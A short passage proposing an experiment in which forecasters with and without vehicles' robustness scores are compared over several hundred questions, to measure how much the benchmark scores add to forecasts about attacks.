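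Such forecasts could also test the value of benchmarks directly. One group of forecasters would receive the vehicles' robustness scores and information about the cost of attacks, likely motives and past incidents. Another group would receive the same information without the scores. If the first group's forecasts were no more accurate over several hundred questions, the scores would have added little to the other information.
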